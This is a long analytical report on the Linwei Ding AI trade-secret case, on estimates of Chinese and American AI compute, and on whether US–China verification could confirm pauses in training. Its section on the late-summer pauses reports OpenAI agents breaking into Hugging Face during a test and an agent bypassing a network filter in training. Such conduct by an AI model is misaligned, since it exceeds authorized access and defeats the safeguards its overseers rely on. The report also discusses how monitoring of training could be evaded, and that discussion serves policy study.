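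Prosecutors asked for a sentence of nearly six years, according to Atkins (2026) in *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*, while the defense asked for three months of home confinement. On September 1, Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for a "systematic, brazen" theft. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

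On October 19 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus. It says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed capital in exchange for a stake. MiraclePlus denies having invested in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. According to the indictment, however, Ding signed an agreement on November 20, 2023 that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of his company. Perhaps the money was never paid, because the FBI searched his home less than seven weeks later.

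China's commerce ministry responded to the sanctions by saying that the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The sanctions add no evidence about the Chinese state. The State Department can impose them without convincing a jury, and the companies it named are a startup and its alleged backers.

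### What Google's papers would teach

The indictment sorts the stolen trade secrets into seven categories, which the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan* summarizes. The first three are about Google's TPUs and correspond to the first three rows below. The other four extend to the GPUs Google buys, its cluster software and its network cards. The last column is an estimate of what each subject would be useful for.

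| Subject | What the papers cover | Possible use to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| TPU chips | Instruction sets and internal specifications of the processor, its memory access and the links between chips | Designing a similar chip |
| TPU machines and systems | Design, performance and operation | Connecting thousands of chips |
| TPU software | Communication between chips, and how to assign groups of them to different jobs | Keeping more chips busy |
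| GPU systems | Architecture and operation of machines built around purchased chips | Building clusters from Nvidia or Chinese GPUs |
| Cluster software | Coordinating thousands of chips as one supercomputer | Running large training jobs |
| Network cards | Google's own "SmartNIC" and its software | Moving data between servers faster |

All of this is about how to build and run a training cluster, so it belongs to the layer of methods even though the subject is hardware. It would be valuable to a Chinese company that can't buy enough good chips, because better software gets more work out of the chips it has. If a cluster of 10,000 chips goes from 30% utilization to 40%, it does as much work as about 13,300 chips at 30%. Prosecutors said the papers would have let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process".

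Benefiting from this software would have been harder than that suggests. Google wrote much of it for its own chips, so another company would have to adapt it. That company would also need a factory able to make a chip as advanced as a TPU, which US export controls are meant to prevent. Zhisuan was a new company trying to raise money, so its claim that it could easily copy Google's platform was partly a sales pitch.

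None of the categories covers how many TPUs Google owns, where they are or which model it was training. Some documents may have mentioned these details in passing, but someone who had read all 14,000 pages would still have needed something like Epoch AI's count of cooling towers in Omaha to estimate how many chips were there.

The papers could help an outsider's estimates in two smaller ways. Real performance data might replace the usual guess about utilization, at least for Google's hardware of the time. Chip designs can also reveal future products. The first indictment, in March 2024, mentioned designs for the sixth generation of TPUs, which Google did not announce until that May. By late 2026 that advance notice was of little use, because Google was already selling the seventh generation.

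### Other court cases

Ding is the only person a US jury has convicted of economic espionage related to AI, and he no longer stands convicted of it. The other notable cases are more varied:

| Company and date | Accusation | Link to China |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, August 2025 | An engineer copied confidential files about Grok before leaving for OpenAI (civil suit) | None alleged; the destination was an American competitor |
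| xAI, September 2025 | OpenAI hired xAI employees to get its secrets, which OpenAI denies (civil suit) | None alleged |
| Google and other companies, February 2026 | Three engineers took secrets about processor security and sent some to Iran (criminal charges) | None alleged; the link is to Iran |
| Apple, 2018 | An engineer took files on self-driving cars before joining the Chinese carmaker XPeng (guilty plea in 2022) | Yes, but not a frontier AI lab |

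Both cases in which a frontier lab says it lost model secrets involve another American lab. Two cases are too few to support a general rule, and companies may sue domestic competitors more readily because an American court can order them to pay. But the cases do show that labs have reasons unrelated to China to worry about departing employees.

### Claims that spies are already inside

Several people with relevant experience believe that Chinese spying on AI companies goes far beyond these cases. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, testified about it before the House Select Committee on China on June 25, 2026. He described a campaign that combines hacking, human agents, academic cooperation and investment, and said it had been instrumental in China's economic and military rise (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*).

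Shedd's experience lends weight to his account of the general pattern, which many prosecutions in other industries support. But he was talking about commercial and technological secrets of every kind, over decades, so his account can't show whether anyone has penetrated a particular AI lab. John Yang, who heads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, asked for "a scalpel, not a sledgehammer" and was among those who warned the committee against broad measures.

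Amodei, who heads an American AI company, said in 2025 that he assumed foreign spies had already obtained some sensitive information from such companies. He might know of incidents that outsiders don't, but he gave no example. His company was also asking the government for help with security.

The most specific claim comes from Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years and resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he told a podcast in October that he was "90% sure" China had spies in both companies, but offered no evidence. According to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro”* (2026), he also said that employees talk about the subject internally, sometimes as a joke. He declined to name anyone, said he didn't want a witch hunt, and acknowledged that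 he was not an expert on security procedures.

The South China Morning Post also covered the interview. 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, which summarizes the Post's report in Chinese, says that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, called the claim irresponsible. It is fair to object to a public accusation made without evidence, particularly one that casts suspicion on thousands of Chinese colleagues, but the objection doesn't show that the labs are free of spies.

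Simple arithmetic can produce Coxon's estimate. If each company had 5,000 employees, and each employee independently had a 1 in 1,700 chance of secretly passing information to China, the chance that both companies had at least one such person would be about 90%. So someone who thinks such disloyalty is rare, but not extremely rare, could arrive at Coxon's number without knowing of a single case. With a chance of 1 in 17,000 per person, the result would be only about 6%. Nobody outside the intelligence services, and perhaps nobody inside them, has a good basis for choosing between these two rates.

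The estimate also doesn't distinguish between a spy who can see training code and one who can't see anything sensitive. Coxon uses it to argue that an American lead is worth little because China can steal the results whenever it likes, and that a US slowdown would therefore slow China as well. The second claim depends on how much Chinese labs rely on stolen or copied work, including distillation, and a guess about spies can't settle that.

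Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster, links the claim to a statistic, writing that nearly 40% of the staff of American AI labs are Chinese. The underlying figure, from the think tank MacroPolo, is that researchers from China made up 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States, compared with 37% for Americans. That figure covers universities as well as companies, so it isn't a count of lab employees, and it doesn't measure spying. Coxon thinks a ban on hiring Chinese citizens is likely, and the figure suggests how much talent the labs could lose under one.

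In November 2026, US officials also said they suspected that a business associate of Jensen Huang, who had just lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive, worked for Chinese intelligence. China denies it, and Nigel Inkster, a former director of operations at the British intelligence service MI6, says no one has offered solid evidence either way.

### Why detected cases are a poor guide

Google logged employees' file transfers and used software and human analysts to look for suspicious behavior, but it did not find Ding's main set of files until more than 19 months after his first upload. By then he had uploaded a second batch from China and presented his startup at a public event. Someone who had copied the same documents once and kept quiet might never have come to Google's attention.

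Companies don't always announce the security breaches they find. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff, but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The New York Times made the breach public in July 2024. Governments may also keep quiet about a spy they have found, because a trial can expose how their intelligence service found the person or because the service would rather keep watching.

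The cases that reach court are also a skewed sample. People who copy files are more likely to be prosecuted than people who memorize a number or answer a friend's question, because copying leaves a log. Amateurs are more likely to be prosecuted than trained agents. Cases with a Chinese connection are probably overrepresented too, because security staff and prosecutors look for one. Google restricts network access for employees traveling in China, so an engineer stealing for a company in France would set off fewer alarms. The Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 and ended it after complaints of bias and the collapse of several prosecutions of academics.

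There have therefore been more thefts than the known ones, and China may account for a smaller share of all thefts than of known thefts. The size of a known theft is also a poor measure of the damage. Ding took 14,000 pages about Google's infrastructure, but a rival might learn more from the few lines of code that Amodei worries about, which an employee could take to a new job without uploading anything.

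## How US visibility into China compares

Americans studying what China is building also start with satellite images and public records, though most of the records are in Chinese. Intelligence agencies on both sides presumably know more than anyone publishes. Based on public sources, the United States appears open about its hardware and secretive about its methods, while China appears to be the reverse. The table shows how far this holds at each layer. Open-weight models, in the last row, are those whose parameters anyone can download.

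| Layer | What outsiders can see of the United States | What outsiders can see of China |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Good. Filings and permits can confirm estimates made from images, as SpaceX's S-1 did for Colossus 2. | Fair. Buildings and cooling are visible, but analysts usually have to infer the chips, and they can only guess at smuggled ones. |
| Users | Fair. Rental contracts are often secret, but listed partners have to disclose some of the largest. | Poor. The biggest tenant is a private company, and its landlords seldom name it. |
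| Training runs | Poor. SpaceX named the site where it is training Grok 5, and OpenAI gave a minimum number of chips for Astra, but neither gave the length of the run. | Mixed. Some developers publish enough to calculate a run's compute, but only after it has finished. |
| Methods | Poor. System cards mention techniques without enough detail to repeat them. | Good for many open-weight models, whose developers describe the design and training at length. Poor for closed models. |

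### Huawei's Horinger site

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the campus's computing capacity with the same cooling model that Epoch AI uses for American sites. The estimate leaves out the northern zone because its roofs have few or no cooling units, and modern AI servers need more cooling because they tend to be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. The other two zones had four apparently finished buildings, with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power.

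According to the Spanish technology site Xataka, Epoch AI's two cross-checks gave 304 MW from the substation and 230 MW from the backup generators. These totals are similar, so the power estimate is probably about as good as those for many American sites.

The chip count needed more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* lists only 170 MW in use, because one of the four buildings isn't running yet and Epoch assumes the racks in the others are about 76% full. That percentage is a reported average for the whole Horinger New Area, the development zone around the campus. If Huawei's own racks were full, the three buildings would use about 224 MW.

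Cottier and Bye infer which chips are inside from estimates of Huawei's chip sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. This gives 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Judging by Huawei's disclosures, a 910C has about 0.76 times the computing speed of an H100. They estimate the total at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

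SpaceX's S-1 listed the number, type and power of the chips at Colossus 2, so nobody had to guess how full the racks were or which chips were on sale when the building opened. Most American sites have no such filing, so Epoch AI also infers their chips from purchases. In the United States, an air permit might also have listed the size of the backup generators.

Dating the buildings also took some guesswork. Epoch AI counts three of them as running because they look finished and colored fringes on some cooling fans suggest that the fans are turning. It also noticed parked cars at one building. It gave less weight to similar fringes at Meta's Huntsville site. Chinese local records can be useful too. For the fourth building, Epoch AI found a local government announcement of a "completion acceptance filing" from around September 23, 2026, and added three months for installing servers.

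The main conclusion, that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, holds despite these guesses. Even the top of the interval is only 13%. The figure falls to 5.5% with Epoch AI's higher estimate for Colossus 2 from the end of November.

The estimate depends more on the type of chip than on the cooling. Horinger has 18% of the IT power that Colossus 2 had in June, but Huawei's chips perform much less computation per watt. With chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same 170 MW would support about 200,000 H100-equivalents, well above the top of the interval. Huawei has an obvious reason to use its own chips, so the estimate is unlikely to be wrong about the chip type at Horinger.

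### A tour of the Galaxy campus

Some Chinese sites are open to foreign visitors. In September 2026 a team from SemiAnalysis toured Galaxy, a campus that the green technology company Envision is building in Ulanqab, another data center hub in Inner Mongolia. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros et al., 2026) reports that Envision plans up to 800 MW of IT capacity there. The company had delivered the first 120 MW within a year, at a fifth of the US cost. Work on the rest was still under way.

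The visitors saw equipment that a satellite would have missed. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a 5 MW hall where transformers turn grid electricity directly into 800-volt direct current for the racks. Elsewhere on the campus, liquid-cooled and air-cooled servers share a water loop, so they need no central chiller plant. An analyst who estimated the site's power by counting chillers could get it badly wrong, and a visit might have corrected the estimate.

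The visit also helps check Envision's own publicity. Global Times' *World's largest single AI computing facility enters operation in China's Ulanqab* (2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, reported on August 6 that the campus was complete and in operation, with a planned capacity of 2 GW and room for a million GPUs. A month later, the visitors found 120 MW. By Epoch AI's usual factor, that would supply only about 69,000 chips drawing 1,000 watts each. The gap is larger than in xAI's January announcement about Colossus 2, which overstated the site's power threefold.

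Envision presumably chose what to show on the company tour, unlike in an inspection. SemiAnalysis sells data on Chinese data centers, so it had a commercial reason to present the trip as a discovery. Tan and colleagues identify the future users only as "two internet giants".

### Who uses China's chips, and how many there are

ByteDance, a private company, is particularly hard to follow among China's internet giants. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that it occupies about a fifth of the country's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it.

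Outsiders can't necessarily tell who owns or uses the chips in a data center, even when its landlord is a listed company. VNET, a Chinese data center company with shares listed in the United States, says its campus in Ulanqab is oriented toward large language models and handles requests related to training. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts the site at 221 MW and 123,000 H100-equivalents, about 50% more computing capacity than Horinger. It lists ByteDance as the chips' owner and user, but marks both as "speculative".

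Uncertainty about the user also makes the hardware estimate less reliable. Epoch AI assumes that VNET's site also uses Huawei's 910C, but ByteDance has less reason than Huawei to prefer that chip. If its chips were as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the site would have about 260,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the listed number.

The same gap exists at the national level. Epoch AI (2026) estimates how many Nvidia chips Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle each own, but attributes all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a group.

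Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing depend on what they count. Mint cites a July 2026 United Nations report that gives the United States 75% of the computing power of the top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The ranking can only include machines that someone has identified, so it may well understate the share of the more secretive country. The 15% matches the earlier estimate from Epoch AI, but the two figures may not be independent, because the UN may have used a database of just over 500 such systems that Epoch AI's *AI data centers* mentions.

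ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total directly, and its two methods both give roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk is confident in that figure only to within an order of magnitude, mainly because nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies smuggle in or use remotely. The top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's compute is less than twice the bottom, so outsiders can estimate one American lab's compute more precisely than China's total.

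In October 2026, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's total higher, at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million on foreign clouds, according to ServerNews. Without the foreign clouds, the total is still more than twice the Chinese government's figure for the end of 2025, though it is also most of a year newer. The institute says the United States has about 16 times as much compute for training. The UN's ratio is five to one, but it covers machines used for any AI work.

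The chips that Chinese companies rent from foreign clouds may be the easiest part of China's AI computing power for the US government to count, because American cloud companies own many of them and could report who their customers are. The institute expects China's use of foreign clouds to reach 2.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, nearly a third of China's total of 8.8 million. A Chinese company could still conceal its use by renting through an intermediary.

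Power is a poor substitute for any of these estimates because it understates the American lead in computing capacity. Everlyn and colleagues put Chinese data centers of all kinds at over 24 GW, against 56 GW in the United States at the end of 2026, a ratio of little more than two to one. The lead in computing capacity is wider, largely because of chips. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei makes in 2026 to have less than 4% of the combined computing capacity of Nvidia's.

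### What Chinese developers publish

DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, from December 2024, gives nearly everything an outsider would need to estimate a training run. DeepSeek used 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, for 2.788 million GPU-hours. That would have taken about 57 days if all the chips ran throughout. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

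A reader can check these numbers against each other. Pretraining took 2.664 million of the GPU-hours, and the usual formula gives its compute:

6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Dividing the number of operations by the GPU-hours gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 34% of an H800's theoretical speed in 16-bit arithmetic. That is within the normal range, but DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, and utilization would be about 17% of the chip's theoretical speed in that format. The figures are plausible together, but they come only from DeepSeek. They also leave out earlier research and experiments, and don't show how many other chips the company owned. Still, outsiders can't do even this limited check on Astra.

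*GLM-5*, a February 2026 technical report from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), describes a model with 744 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active for each token, trained on 28.5 trillion tokens. The same formula gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP before reinforcement learning, about twice the figure for DeepSeek-V3. The report also explains how Z.ai had the model generate practice answers on some chips while others updated its parameters, so that neither group had to wait for the other. An American system card might mention reinforcement learning without describing how the lab organized it.

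Chinese developers have become more guarded about which chips they use for training. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no indication of the hardware used for at least 40% of top models. Z.ai was the only notable lab it found to have documented training on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek named its Nvidia chips in 2024, but its model cards and technical reports have not disclosed any training on Ascend, though it is widely reported to have done some. It may not want to publicize problems with domestic chips or draw attention to the foreign ones it still has.

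### Exceptions on both sides

Private American companies disclose less about their hardware, but outsiders can learn about some of them from listed suppliers, as they do with OpenAI. In 2025, when xAI was still private, SemiAnalysis tracked its power supply through Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. Solaris had about 400 MW of turbines serving xAI, and xAI accounted for about 1,140 MW (67%) of its 1,700 MW order book. Outsiders could therefore see how much xAI planned to build long before SpaceX's prospectus disclosed it. They can learn about ByteDance from VNET in the same way, if ByteDance is its customer, but they have learned much less.

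Americans can follow the trend in Chinese capital spending through listed companies' published accounts, but those accounts leave out much of the market. Everlyn and colleagues count $20 billion of capital spending by Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier. The total omits ByteDance, which they call the largest spender. VNET and GDS, the only two Chinese data center landlords listed in the United States, have won barely a third of the orders that ByteDance and Alibaba have placed since 2024.

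Some of the largest planned Chinese sites are known through leaks. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* cites unnamed sources on a planned DeepSeek site of roughly 1 GW in Ulanqab, which could begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028. The newsletter Interconnected found some support for these plans in a DeepSeek job advertisement for data center engineers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* analyzes a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, discusses the company's computing infrastructure.

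Tom's Hardware reports that a single unnamed source also told Bloomberg that Z.ai had finished a 1 GW data center with only Chinese chips and had switched part of it on. If the full 1 GW were IT power and the chips were as efficient as Horinger's, the completed site would have about 476,000 H100-equivalents, nearly six times Horinger's capacity. Cottier and Bye searched China's major data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Both accounts could be right if Z.ai has switched on only a small part of its site.

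Openness about methods depends more on whether a developer gives away its models than on its nationality. Meta released the weights of Llama 3 in 2024, along with a paper that put the largest version's training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. IBM, another American company, did far better than DeepSeek or Alibaba in the 2025 Transparency Index. (The index also grades matters such as usage policies, so a company can explain its model's design well and still score badly.)

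Alibaba released the weights of many earlier models, but not those of Qwen3-Max, its largest model as of September 2025. It said the model had more than a trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is more detail than OpenAI has given about any recent flagship. But it didn't say how many of the parameters were active, so outsiders can't calculate the training compute. ByteDance, which may be China's largest user of AI computing, also keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private. Americans can see little of its hardware or of how it trains its flagship models.

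## Whether China could tell if US labs slowed down

In late summer 2026, two American labs said they had stopped part of their training. Chinese analysts could read the announcements the same day and then look for signs that they were true.

On August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in "deployment-focused" reinforcement learning. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Both steps followed a July security test in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. On August 31 Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. On September 20 an OpenAI agent bypassed a network filter during training. The company said it would "pause all other training, evaluation,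 and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

The wording alone makes these statements hard to check. An outsider would need to know which models OpenAI counts as its most capable and which of Anthropic's environments carry a higher risk, and a lab could still train a large model without breaking any of these promises.

### What the public record would have shown

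Spending figures would have come too late. The accounts in Anthropic's S-1, which it published in late October, run only to the end of June. Later accounts won't show whether Anthropic slowed down either, because its computing costs include idle chips. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts. Microsoft reports its share of OpenAI's losses each quarter, but one quarterly figure for the whole company can't show what happened in two weeks of August.

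An analyst would have learned even less from construction. A campus takes a year or more to build, and its contracts run for several years, so a developer has no reason to stop construction during a short pause. A satellite image of new roofs in September would have been consistent with either a real pause or a fake one.

Model releases were a misleading sign of whether the labs had slowed down, because a lab usually finishes most of a model's training weeks before the release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 the day after its post, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra six days after it lifted the hold on its big run. These releases made it look as if neither lab had slowed down. OpenAI's public summary of Astra's training data doesn't give the dates of the training.

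A missing release is slightly better evidence. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. That fits the announced pause but would also fit an ordinary delay, and the information again came from inside the company.

Employees are probably the best source. The people who run training jobs would notice within a day if the jobs stopped, so a false announcement would depend on all of them keeping quiet. But most have signed confidentiality agreements, and those who talk may only know about a part of the company that the announcement doesn't cover. Jacob Coxon, for example, had worked on pretraining, which Anthropic's statement didn't mention.

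Beijing would therefore have had to rely mostly on what the companies said. Their statements had some credibility, since OpenAI was preparing to sell shares and a false claim could have led to lawsuits. But both labs were under pressure over their agents' behavior and stood to gain from looking careful.

### Why idle, training and serving chips look alike

Electricity use is the one physical sign that could have changed within days. Suppose the paused work had filled the first two buildings at Stargate Abilene, which have 206 MW of IT power, and OpenAI had left the chips idle. If idle equipment draws a fifth of its full power, consumption would have fallen by about 165 MW. The utility would have noticed, and a thermal satellite might have. The public figures for the whole Texas grid would not have shown it, because the drop would have been only about 0.2% of the grid's peak demand of around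 85 GW.

But OpenAI had good reason not to leave the chips idle. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, two weeks on 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips costs about $170 million. A company short of computing capacity would have given the chips to ChatGPT users or to research that the pause didn't cover, and the buildings would have used about as much power as before.

Someone with a sensitive electricity meter can sometimes tell whether a site is training models or serving customers. In pretraining, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in unison, so a site's power use can swing every few seconds. Power use for serving customers rises and falls with their daily activity. A satellite that passes overhead occasionally can't record either pattern, and operators may use batteries to smooth the rapid swings.

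This method works particularly poorly for reinforcement learning, because much of the work is a model writing practice answers, which is nearly the same computation as writing answers for customers. The announced pauses mainly covered reinforcement learning, so even an analyst with a meter at every building might have missed them.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) similarly think that power readings in general would be difficult to use for classifying a chip's work if a government was trying to hide it. This might become feasible if inspectors could see the code for a while, because they could then record the power readings that each kind of work produces on that hardware.

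The missing computation wouldn't have been noticeable later either. Astra's cluster could perform about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in two weeks with 8-bit arithmetic, a difference too small to detect given the eightfold uncertainty about how much computation Astra's whole training run used.

A slowdown lasting a year would be easier to notice. The labs would probably order fewer chips, and their new models would improve more slowly. But they might keep buying chips to serve more customers, or keep training and use the new models only internally.

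### What inspectors and chips could establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper without formal peer review, divides the problem of verifying a hypothetical treaty into two tasks. A verifier has to confirm that the other side's declared uses of AI chips are accurate, and that there are no undeclared uses, either in spare time on known chips or in secret data centers.

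The table combines their assessment with those of the other verification papers. The last column is a judgment about what China could do without American permission.

| Method | What it could establish | Main weakness | Does it need US consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Location, construction and cooling capacity | Can't show the type of work | No |
| Energy monitoring | Whether a site is busy, and perhaps what kind of work it does | Operators can disguise the pattern | Not for thermal images from space; yes for meters on site |
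| Supplier records | How many chips exist and who received them | Smuggling, resale and chips already sold | Not for orders from Chinese suppliers; in practice yes for Nvidia's records |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Which training runs took place | Depends on how many people know and how well they lie | Yes, for a lawful program |
| Inspections | Number, type and location of chips | Inspectors may not know of every site | Yes |
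| Checks on or beside the chips | Whether chips did the declared work | Unfinished technology and tampering | Yes |
| National intelligence | Possibly any of these | Hard for anyone else to confirm | No |

Baker and colleagues treat satellites and open sources only as supplements to stronger methods. Nearly all the methods that could confirm a training pause need American cooperation, and the exception is spying.

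Inspectors could start soonest, because counting chips and installing cameras requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for secret buildings, because one large run may be able to use many small sites, perhaps with 5,000 chips each. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, adds that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, while 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the controlled goods in the nuclear trade. This concentration helps whoever can read those companies' records, which is more likely to be Washington than Beijing.

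A count of chips still doesn't show what they are being used for. To check that, Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center keeps a register of its jobs and a verifier reruns some of them. The data center must then show that the chip-hours not accounted for are too few for a forbidden training run.

The compute that verifiers can't account for can be large. A site with 100,000 GB200s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verifiers could account for 95% of them, the remaining 10.8 million would be enough for about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilization. That is more than 20 times the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

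Rerunning jobs also requires a computer that both governments trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Other proposals avoid showing anyone the code:

- **Random challenges:** An auditor sends a puzzle to a randomly chosen chip. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else. Belfield notes that the auditor learns nothing about the work itself, which protects secrets but also means that the test can't tell training from serving.
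- **Network taps:** Devices that both sides have vetted copy the traffic between chips and check it against the declared work.
- **Narrow connections:** Inspectors divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, and allow very little data in or out of each group. Text for customers still gets through, but the much larger updates that chips exchange in training do not.

The last idea suits a pause fairly well, since the company could keep serving customers on the same chips. Scher and Thiergart think it needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus physical access and monitoring. Most of the other methods still needed years of development when they wrote in November 2024. A year later, Baker and colleagues still expected that cheaters could get around the chip-level methods until researchers made substantial progress. They were also considering thousands of chips working for several months,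 so a two-week pause would be harder to verify.

How much access a treaty would need depends on its limit on training compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft US–Chinese agreement that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP and ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP with 16-bit arithmetic, so a hidden group that small isn't much of a danger. The first two buildings at Abilene could in theory reach the limit in under an hour and a half. Monthly inspections would be no use there, so the draft gives inspectors continuous physical access.

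The draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. The draft calls for sacrifices that few governments would accept, and it says the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

### Would evaluators inside the labs convince Beijing?

Before any inspections, US labs may take the smaller step of letting outside evaluators work inside them. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to this in his September 12, 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment.

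Such people could see things no satellite can, including which training jobs are running. They may also be willing to embarrass their hosts. METR, a plausible candidate for the work, reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Beijing would object that the lab chooses the evaluators and can ask them to leave. If they are Americans, their government can also pressure them, and a Chinese official might assume it already does. They may also have to keep most of what they see confidential, in which case Beijing would get a short public statement instead of the evidence behind it.

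Access is a separate problem. An evaluator who sits with one team knows about the jobs on that team's clusters but might not know about undeclared use, such as a cluster rented under another name. Scher and Thiergart raise the related difficulty of making sure, when testing a finished model, that the lab has handed over the right one.

The evaluators would still be useful to China. If one of them said publicly that OpenAI had trained through its pause, Beijing could believe it, since an American evaluator would have little reason to invent the story. The evaluators' silence would be much weaker evidence that the pause was real. It would be stronger evidence if they came from a country that both governments trust, or if the team included a Chinese member, though no lab is likely to agree to a Chinese member.

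### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The two governments have a place to discuss such things. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led it.

After Xi's visit to the White House that month, both sides announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost the same. The American version calls the subject "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and promises another exchange "by" November, while the Chinese version says "in" November. China's foreign ministry said on September 28 it was willing to keep talking, while stressing the central role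 of the United Nations, Xinhua reported.

Describing the agenda on November 10, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A lab could learn from a rival's tests without either government finding out how much training is happening in the other country.

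Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the Chinese account relayed by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to stay under human control. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human decision. No written statement from the talks contains this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

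The next dialogue was due on November 27, according to 聯合新聞網. Neither government is known to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither side has published anything about the dialogue that mentions a limit on training or a way to check one. Trump's position is unclear. He told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted to regulate AI for safety, according to 聯合新聞網's *川普稱與習近平對AI監管有共識 將合作制定安全規範*, but VOA quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". The US might use the incident channel to tell China about a pause, and a government that lied through it would risk more than a company that exaggerated in a blog post, but Beijing would still have to rely on what it was told.

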